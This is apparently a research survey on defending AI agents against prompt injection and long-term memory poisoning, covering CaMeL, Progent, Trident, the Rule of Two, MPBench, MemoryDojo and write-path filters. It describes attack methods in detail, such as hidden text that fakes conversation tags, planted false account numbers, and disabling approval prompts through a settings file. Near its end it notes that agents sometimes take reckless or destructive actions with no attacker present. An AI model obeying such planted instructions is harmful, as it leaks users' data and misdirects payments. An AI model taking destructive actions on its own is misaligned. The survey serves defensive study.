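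In March 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which closes a gap in this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with their example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the task without reading the notes, so nothing in them can change the plan. The quarantined model extracts the name and address from the notes, and an instruction planted there could make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent would then send the document to the attacker, even though its plan had not changed.

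CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | File tool | The notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes |
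| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Fetch the document | File tool | The drive, using a name from the notes |
| Send the document to the address | Mail tool, after a policy check | – |

Before each call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow mail only to addresses the user already trusts. If Bob's address is one of them, the document goes out. If not, the agent asks the user, who may notice the attacker's address. An instruction in the notes to delete files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the quarantined model cannot add one.

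With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Trident*, which proposed a rival design in November 2026, reported a larger drop in completed tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL still stopped every attack but completed only 42% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. The difference in models may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

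CaMeL controls where data goes but doesn't check whether it is true. If someone changes the document's name in the notes to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the program can send him the wrong file without breaking a rule. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent harm done by text alone, such as a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper shows that information can also leak through side channels, for example when an attacker can infer a private value from an error.

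### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which security researchers developed in the 1970s. The system labels each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever it computes from that data. A confidentiality label records who may see a value, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. If $L$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, a value $y$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has the label

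$$L(y) = \min_i L(x_i)$$

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises the rule that a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. In its example, an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email keeps its untrusted label. The mail tool still accepts the message because the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. *SPA* (2026) applies the same rule to anything the quarantined model writes, so an attacker's text stays untrusted after the model summarises it.

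Labels are hard to add to an ordinary agent. Once its model has read an untrusted email, everything the model writes afterwards depends on that email, so a strict policy would block every later action. *Trident* (2026) calls this build-up label creep. FIDES, a 2025 system, reduces it by storing untrusted values in variables that the planning model cannot see.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

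CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to a certain person. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of the task. These policies enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

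A model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, and the model proposes rules that permit it. A solver, which settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed one, $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

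$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other update needs approval. Another email with an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger may fool the model into proposing that permission, but the model cannot grant it.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly preserved the agent's usefulness. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low rate came from the policies that the model wrote, and the solver contributed nothing to it. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

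In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small Qwen model that both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious step as a routine part of the task, so the model would add a rule allowing it. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, no defence | Tasks completed under standard attack, Progent |
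|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. That figure also includes office tasks on which the model ignored every injection even without Progent. On banking and Slack alone, the mean fell from about 39% without a defence to 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they acknowledge these limits.

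With Progent, the agent completed less than half as many Slack tasks as without it, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which would explain some of the lost tasks. Progent did better in a harder test, the automated attacks of Ma and colleagues. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and about half the time without a defence. Across the models in that test, Progent lowered the completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by at most 7 percentage points.

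### Sandboxes and fences

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach. *SPA* can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system, few privileges and a time limit. The accounting tool that secretly copies invoices to its supplier could not send them without a network connection, but rules about the tool's arguments would not stop it.

However, many useful tools need network access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Users may also leave it off. The agent OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but the security company Sophos notes that this is optional and that OpenClaw's documentation describes it as an imperfect boundary. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that the task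 requires, such as one that sends email.

A fence, as *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) defines it, revokes every tool that an injection might call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. Some fences restore the tools only in a new session. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot reply with an image link that carried the user's data, much like the links in Imprompter. A fence that disabled image loading before Copilot read the email would have stopped the leak.

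### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, gives developers a simple test for a whole agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

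Meta reasons that the worst attacks need all three properties. For an injection to steal private email, it has to reach the agent, and the agent has to read the email and send it out. Blocking any one of these steps stops the theft, however persuasive the injection is. An email assistant could read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), work in a test environment without real data (removing B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). If a task needs all three properties, Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised.

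The firm's invoice agent has all three because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the accounts and enters payments. The firm could accept mail only from known suppliers, though that would not help if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox. Alternatively, an employee could approve each payment, but the defence would then depend partly on the employee's attention.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, an agent without access to private data can send spam. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or the less serious results of prompt injection. Under the rule, a new session also counts as a fresh start, which is unsafe if the agent's long-term memory contains text from an outsider. *Trident* avoids this problem by treating everything written by earlier tasks as untrusted.

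### Requests that leave the plan to an email

An agent can plan in advance when it is asked to pay a particular bill. *Trident* gives a harder example, in which a manager has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and several other requests, and the user asks the agent to take care of them. The right plan depends on the email's contents, so an agent that fixes its plan before reading the email cannot finish the job.

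Few tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to revise its plan, which made plan-first defences look more practical than they were. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, while FIDES's developers count 20. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to revise its plan, and Li and colleagues found none of the defences they compared ready for real use. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, agents using two different models completed 47% and 37% of ordinary tasks without a defence, but both completed fewer than 7% with Progent. Li and colleagues blame the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools, about 33 per task on average.

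*Trident* lets untrusted text influence the plan, but only in limited ways. One model reads the email and has no permissions. A second model makes the plan and can request from the first only information with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice or which of three known suppliers sent it. A third writes the rules without access to the email or the planner's requests. For the caterer, the rules allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's own records. A planted notice of new bank details therefore cannot redirect the money, but a false amount below the limit could still be paid.

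An answer with $k$ possible values gives the planner at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. If the administrator limits the total to $b$ bits, the attacker's text can lead the agent along at most $2^b$ different courses of action. The researchers proved this and checked it by computer. But in their tests, the median run used at least 19 bits for answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses. They had set the limits too high to take effect, so they credit their results to the rules, the user's review and the hiding of the text.

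They compared several designs on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, ReplanInject, where part of the plan depends on outside content in almost every task. These results are percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with every approval request granted.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Attack success on ReplanInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.6 | 58.9 | 12.9 |
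| CaMeL | 46.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| FIDES without approvals | 38.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| FIDES with approvals | 84.5 | 75.2 | 6.0 |
| Progent | 83.5 | 55.7 | 7.0 |
| Trident | 79.4 | 64.4 | 3.4 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were secure but almost useless on these tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, and in 574 others it blocked a call that had nothing to do with the attacker. FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. But in 90% of runs its planner read text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user could stop an attack. Trident cost 10 to 24 cents per run, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

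Some requests are too vague for any of these designs. If the user says only "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish a task Jane wanted from one an attacker added. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, 14 to 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when every approval request was granted. Ma and colleagues found that at most 11% of attacks on Progent succeeded, however vague the request. But for many of the vaguest requests, Progent's policy allowed only reading, which would also block any change the user wanted.

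### Who writes the policy

A reference monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written (*Agenra*, 2026). The people who set it up must also correctly describe what each tool does and which sources they trust. This is hard because a trusted search tool can return text that an attacker wrote. The user's request can also mislead the system if it includes text pasted from a stranger.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, while automatic updates still depend on a model to ignore malicious instructions in tool results. In *Trident*'s tests, where the researchers approved every update, 7 to 42% of ReplanInject attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model used, because an injection could lead the automatic policy writer to widen the rules.

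Keeping outside text away from the policy writer seems to matter more than writing careful rules by hand. Trident normally also relies on an administrator's permanent rules, which neither the agent nor the user can override. When the researchers replaced these with generic rules, the share of attacked tasks that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and the attack success rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%, compared with 68.1% without any defence.

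### Do people read what they approve?

CaMeL, Progent, Trident and the Rule of Two all leave the decision to a person when their rules do not settle a case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

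The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Even so, a security design that relies on people to catch most bad requests is unlikely to work if they see dozens of requests a day. Trident's best result, in which no ReplanInject attack succeeded, assumes the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. If the user approves everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeed, depending on the model. The second result is more useful to a buyer because it does not depend on the user's attention.

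Approval also fails if the agent can switch it off. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes how Copilot's agent mode asked before running terminal commands but not before editing files in the project. One of those files contained a setting that could turn off every confirmation.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a model-based classifier the default replacement for most permission prompts in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, far more than the testers did. But the decision now depends on a model again, and an attacker can try to mislead that model too. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. OpenAI advises businesses that permission controls must keep working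 even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

People seem to pay more attention when approving a whole plan than when approving a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality, not safety, but they suggest that users read the plans.

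## 2026: memories poisoned by ordinary reading

A permission check applies to the action an agent is about to take, but the agent may have saved its reason for that action weeks earlier. Unlike AgentPoison and MINJA, the newer attacks need no access to the memory or the agent. Many agents save whatever seems useful in the emails, pages and files they read, so an attacker only has to put text where the agent will find it and save it.

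Torres and colleagues give the example of an office worker who receives an email saying that a coworker has a new address. The worker's agent saves the address. When the worker later asks the agent to write to the coworker, the agent sends the message to the attacker.

### Demonstrations and use in the wild

Security researchers demonstrated two of the documented cases. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2025 post by Johann Rehberger. The post's title describes an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini through prompt injection and "delayed tool invocation", in which the planted instruction takes effect only later.

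Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) shows how a web page can plant an attacker's orders in an agent's memory. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, and turned on the assistant's memory. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions, and it adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. The researchers hid text in a web page about national parks and had the assistant read the page. The text imitated the tags that mark where the conversation starts and stops, so the summarising model treated part of the page as its own instructions and copied the attacker's orders into the summary. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversation to the attacker's server. The user saw nothing odd while discussing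 the page, because the hidden text targeted only the summary.

This proof of concept shows that the route works, but not how often it succeeds. Unit 42 left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection.

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported real-world attempts to poison the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend its products. The prompts were embedded in links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in for both a summary and a lasting memory. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software supplies ready-made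 code for the buttons.

These were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many changed anyone's memory. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Unlike in the Bedrock demonstration, the text arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that treats web pages as untrusted but user messages as trusted would let it through.

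### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, divide such an attack into three stages. The agent must write the attacker's claim to memory, retrieve it for a later request and then use it. The chance that the whole attack works is

$$P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

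An attack that succeeds 80% of the time at each stage therefore works only about half the time.

The stages also interfere with each other, because one piece of text has to serve all three. In tests of four published attacks, changes that made the text easier to retrieve reduced how often the claim entered memory from 59% to 47%. Memory software then rewrites much of what it saves, which can remove the words the attacker added for retrieval. Later searches found the original texts 93% of the time when the researchers put them straight into memory, but only 78% of the time after the software had rewritten them.

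Selective saving thus gives some accidental protection, but an attacker can plan for it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a trigger later calls up a false memory. Memory software may discard the trigger as noise, paraphrase it or store it apart from the harmful claim. The paper's attack therefore makes the trigger resemble a name, which models tend to copy exactly, and joins it to the claim in a single statement. This attack succeeded up to 95% of the time.

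Zang and colleagues instead improved their text against all three stages at once, using copies of agents and memory systems on their own computers. Across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, agents saved the claim 76% of the time on average and acted on it 73% of the time. Without planted text, they did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. The attack still worked 58 to 64% of the time when both the software and the models differed from those used to prepare it.

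Success rates depend heavily on what else the agent has read. In Torres and colleagues' tests, agents saved emailed claims about 98% of the time and acted on them about 60% of the time. When Zang and colleagues ran an adapted version of that attack, those rates averaged 42% and 32%. Zang's agents had 1,000 harmless entries in memory, including the correct answers, whereas Torres's agents remembered five simulated days of office work. In another test, Zang and colleagues varied how many items a tool returned, and the success rate of their own attack fell from over 70% with the planted item alone to about 50% when it was one of ten.

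### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The last column applies each one to the invoice agent.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to remember something | The text itself | An email asks the agent to remember a new account number |
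| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads | The model's view of what its system prompt wants it to keep | An email mentions the number as an ordinary fact |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model that summarises the session | Several passages repeat the number, so the summary includes it |
| Experience into procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The agent's view of which steps made up the task | A filing guide includes a step that sends copies elsewhere |

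The first channel requires an instruction to save something, but the second needs only a vague policy. Under OpenClaw's system prompt, for example, the agent was supposed to save relevant or important information, which includes a supplier's account number.

Compaction shortens a long history so the agent can keep working. The model that writes the summary usually isn't instructed to separate what the user said from what a web page said, and it tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can exploit this by stating one claim in several different ways. The attacker can also choose a document length that helps fill the context window, so that compaction happens while the claim is still in it. The summary may then present the claim beside the user's real wishes without showing that they came from different people.

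The fourth channel turns a completed task into a skill. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, does this automatically and revises the skill after later uses. HERMES treats a step as validated if it runs without an error, so a step that sends invoices to a stranger may pass, and later revisions may add steps that depend on it. Dash and colleagues describe this reinforcement as a risk, but their benchmark does not test a skill over repeated revisions.

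### MPBench: two steps, multiplied

That benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. Dash and colleagues ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The agent first reads planted text during a task, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's claim has entered memory. In a new session, the agent receives a related request, and the judge checks whether its response reflects the claim. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the claim entered memory and, of those, the percentage in which it affected the later response. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that influenced a later session.

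| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: written | HERMES: later influence | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
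| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Harmful step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

OpenClaw has no entry for skills because it does not create them from experience.

In the second row, a document contains an instruction to save a claim if the user gives a common reply such as "yes". The agent summarises the document and asks a question, and the user's answer triggers the save. The chance of success at both steps is $0.760 \times 0.928 = 0.705$ on HERMES and $0.679 \times 0.138 = 0.094$ on OpenClaw, although the two agents saved the claim at similar rates.

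Most of that gap comes from how each agent loads its memory. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw loads an entry only if the model calls a memory search tool. HERMES's method may also give the entry extra authority, because a sentence from a stranger's email would then rank with the system prompt, above the user's own request.

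HERMES also has a broader policy on what to keep, so it stored false facts in 64.5% of cases, compared with 8.3% for OpenClaw. It compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviours that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each behaviour contributes.

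The absolute rates are uncertain too. A different model might resist more or fewer of the attacks. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers supplied the planted text directly and labelled it as untrusted outside data, a warning that a real agent might not receive. On the other hand, they wrote each follow-up request to match the planted claim, and a real user might not ask about that subject for months.

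### MemoryDojo: one poisoned result and many later tasks

MPBench measures the effects of poisoning one session later, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effects of a single poisoned tool result over up to 60 sessions. It joins AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences. Each task starts with a fresh context window, so the planted text can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker's goals include a small bank transfer and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

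The study compared five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session. Memora links facts to fuller records of past sessions. Letta has several layers of memory, one of which the agent always sees. The table shows the percentage of later tasks in which an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Similar tasks, basic text | Similar tasks, optimised text | Mixed tasks | Mixed tasks after a long history |
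|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The systems differed more in what they retrieved than in what they stored. With the basic text, every system except Mem0 stored some form of the attack in at least about 98% of runs. A-MEM then retrieved it for 90% of later tasks, and Graphiti for 33%. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned short facts that did not include the text.

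To optimise the text, a second model received a description of the memory system, proposed new wordings and learned from trials on separate practice tasks. This raised the share of affected tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points. On Letta, the gain came mainly from making the text more persuasive. The agent acted on the text in 64% of the tasks where it retrieved it, up from 24%, while retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks.

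The systems' ranking also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini and the same optimised text, Letta's rate was 4.9%, while Memora's was 48.7%. A developer therefore cannot rely on results from a different model to choose a safe memory system.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original false entry comes back, from propagation, in which the attacker's instruction has spread to other entries. Suppose a false note leads the invoice agent to forward an invoice. At the end of the session, the agent saves a record of its work, which it can later mistake for a precedent. Among sessions that retrieved any of the attack, propagation was present in 18 to 40% with the basic text and 37 to 63% with the optimised text, depending on the system. Several entries that agree may also make the attacker's instruction look like an established rule.

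### Why a long history protected Letta

In mixed tasks that began with an empty memory, Letta was the worst affected of the five systems. More than 30 sessions after the attack, its rate remained at about 15%, while the others' rates had declined. Letta loads a small core memory into every session and searches larger stores when needed, so an instruction that reaches the core comes back even if it does not match the user's request.

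Yang and colleagues then gave each system about 48 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages, before the attack. Letta still stored the planted text in 96% of runs, but it retrieved the text for only 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it.

This is probably because the user's real history had already shaped the core memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing entries influence which new information Letta promotes to the core and how Letta summarises it. An attack left in the searchable stores has to match a request better than hundreds of genuine messages. They did not test this explanation directly, but another of their experiments fits it. When they planted the optimised text halfway through a sequence of similar tasks instead of at the start, Letta's rate fell from 46% to 7%, the largest drop of the five.

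A long history may not protect Letta against every attacker. The optimising model ran its trials on agents with empty memories, so an attacker who practised on agents with full memories might find text that reaches the core. The low rates for the other systems may also understate the risk, since a single success may be enough if the goal is a bank transfer. After a long history, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

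### Is this only delayed prompt injection?

Memory poisoning exploits the same underlying weakness as prompt injection, but the injected text takes effect later. If the delay were the only difference, filters for injected instructions should catch most of these attacks.

Dash and colleagues tested four such filters, including PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections. They compared explicit attacks, which contain commands or obvious repetition, with plausible-looking ones, which present false facts, past successes or working steps.

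| Filter | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Adapting the filters to memory poisoning did not solve the problem. PIGuard caught 47% of plausible-looking attacks, up from 18%, but it caught slightly fewer explicit ones and raised more false alarms. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62%.

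Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of their emails when the emails gave orders, but only 6% when they stated false facts or made polite requests. A standard injection from AgentDojo almost always failed against three of their five agents, but all five often acted on false claims they had saved.

In the MemoryDojo tests with optimised text, every memory system had a higher attack rate in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. For A-MEM, the rate was 44% in later tasks and 19% in the first session. With the basic text, the rate was higher in the first session. A developer who tested only that session could easily miss an attack designed for memory.

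The term "delayed prompt injection" suits a planted command but poorly describes a planted fact. "Our account number now ends in 77" contains no instruction, and an agent should save it if the supplier really wrote it. The wording alone is not enough for any filter to decide whether to save the message. The filter would also need information about who sent it and whether that person may change the account.

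Subtle attacks worked less often than explicit ones. On HERMES, plausible-looking attacks influenced 26 to 36% of later sessions, compared with 37 to 71% for explicit attacks. On OpenClaw, false facts had almost no effect. Filters that catch only commands are still useful because they push attackers towards these less effective methods.

### Checks before the agent saves anything

Dash and colleagues recommend putting defences on the write path, between an agent's decision to save something and its memory. Most agents they describe have no check there. The simplest improvement is a narrower policy on what an agent may save, such as letting the invoice agent save filing preferences but never payment details.

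Torres and colleagues built and measured a more general check, AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for future usefulness ($u$), reliability ($r$), how much it resembles an instruction ($t$) and how trustworthy its origin is ($o$). An ordinary program then computes

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

and saves the entry only if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. Suppose a stranger's email orders the agent to forward all invoices. An instruction has $t = 1$ and an untrusted email has $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the program rejects it. Now suppose the same stranger supplies a false account number. If the model scores it as contact information, $t = 0.1$ and $V$ is only 0.08. Even if the model considers the number completely unreliable, a top score for usefulness gives $U = 0.6$, and the program saves it.

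The formula therefore has the same blind spot as the injection filters, which may help explain its weak results. With GPT-5.4 mini, this setting still admitted at least 71% of the planted entries, whichever memory system the agent used.

The strictest setting did much better. It uses seven scores, which cover possible harm, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. It rejects an entry outright if the harm score is bad enough, and a second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. Three of the four models tested let through an average of 15% of planted entries. The fourth, the small Llama model, could not apply the scores properly and let through 77%.

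Torres and colleagues also added a screen at retrieval that drops irrelevant entries, instructions, and unverifiable claims from untrusted outsiders. With both defences, on average fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour, or 20% with Llama. The agents' answers and tool use were nearly as accurate as before.

These attackers did not know about the defence, and the scoring models have to read the attacker's text. After the adaptive tests of 2025, a low rate against such attackers is only preliminary evidence that the defence works. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Gao and colleagues in which filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later trigger appeared.

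### Provenance has to be more than a label

Provenance, the record of where a memory came from, is hard to fake even when the false fact itself is plausible. If the memory records that an account number came from an outside email, the agent can treat it differently from a number the user typed. Zang and colleagues tested a simple provenance defence and seven others. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 67 to 73% of the time across four settings.

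| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Filter for statistically unusual text | Little change |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 59–63% |
| Model told to look for memory manipulation | 51–57% |
| System prompt warning against retrieved memories | 53–61% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares several lines of reasoning | 51–57% |
| Provenance labels | 51–56% |
| Less weight for old entries, after 100 later sessions on related subjects | 49–59% |
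| Merging entries that conflict | 41–48% |

The provenance labels marked memories from tools as untrusted so that the agent would discount them when planning. The agent still retrieved the false entries as often as before and acted on them in more than half of the cases. A model can ignore a label in its prompt. The permission systems of 2025 and 2026 show how a program outside the model could use the same provenance record to enforce limits. For example, it could block payments to any account known only from an email, however convincing the memory looked.

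Applying that rule strictly would cause label creep, because a summary that combines the user's wishes with a supplier's claims would have to count as untrusted. Dash and colleagues propose avoiding this mixing by isolating sources and using compaction filters that distinguish trusted from untrusted content. They did not measure how well this works.

Merging conflicting entries had the largest effect, partly because each victim's memory in the test already contained the correct answer, which the false claim contradicted. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, the agent has no earlier account number to compare. A genuine change of account also looks like a conflict, and a system that always preferred the old entry would send the payment to a closed account.

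Dash and colleagues also suggest quarantine, in which the agent keeps entries from untrusted sources but cannot act on them as it would on ordinary memories. They report no test of this either. How much work quarantine creates would depend on how entries are released. An office agent learns much of what it knows from other people's emails, and an employee who has to approve every new fact may start doing so as automatically as people accept permission prompts.

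### Cleaning a poisoned memory

Advice on repair is much less developed than the attacks. Microsoft tells users to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and consider clearing the memory if they have clicked a suspicious link. It gives companies queries that search emails and chat messages for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches may show who received or clicked such a link, but they cannot show whether the assistant saved anything. Microsoft reports no test of how well the clean-up works.

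The MemoryDojo results suggest that deleting one entry will often not be enough. In more than half of the Letta sessions that retrieved the optimised attack, at least one of the retrieved entries was a later copy or rewrite, so deleting only the original at that point would have left another version in memory. The chance of missing a version probably grows over time, because each session in which the agent follows the attack's instruction can add another.

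Copies can also be hard to recognise. The agent may have written them itself while doing real work for the user, so a search for the attacker's wording might not find them. In Memora, a harmless fact can link to a full record of the session in which the agent read the planted text. When the agent retrieves the fact, it also retrieves the record. A user who checked only the list of facts would see nothing wrong.

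Yang and colleagues could trace the spread because they compared the memory before and after each write. An agent that kept such a history could restore the last clean copy, but it would lose everything legitimate it had learned since. To remove only the damage, it would also need to record which earlier entries it had read before writing each new one. The firm could then delete every memory derived from the fraudulent email. Neither Microsoft nor Yang and colleagues tested such a repair, and it would not bring back invoices the agent had already sent.

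## 2025 to 2026: failures with no attacker

An agent can also send a firm's invoices to the wrong person when nobody has tried to deceive it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Without an attacker, an agent may still choose a harmful way to finish its task, copy an old mistake from its own memory, or rely on a wrong answer from a tool. An injection filter can't catch these failures because there is no injected text, and a provenance record might show only trusted sources. Permission limits can still help, since they block an action whatever its cause.

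### Blackmail in an invented company

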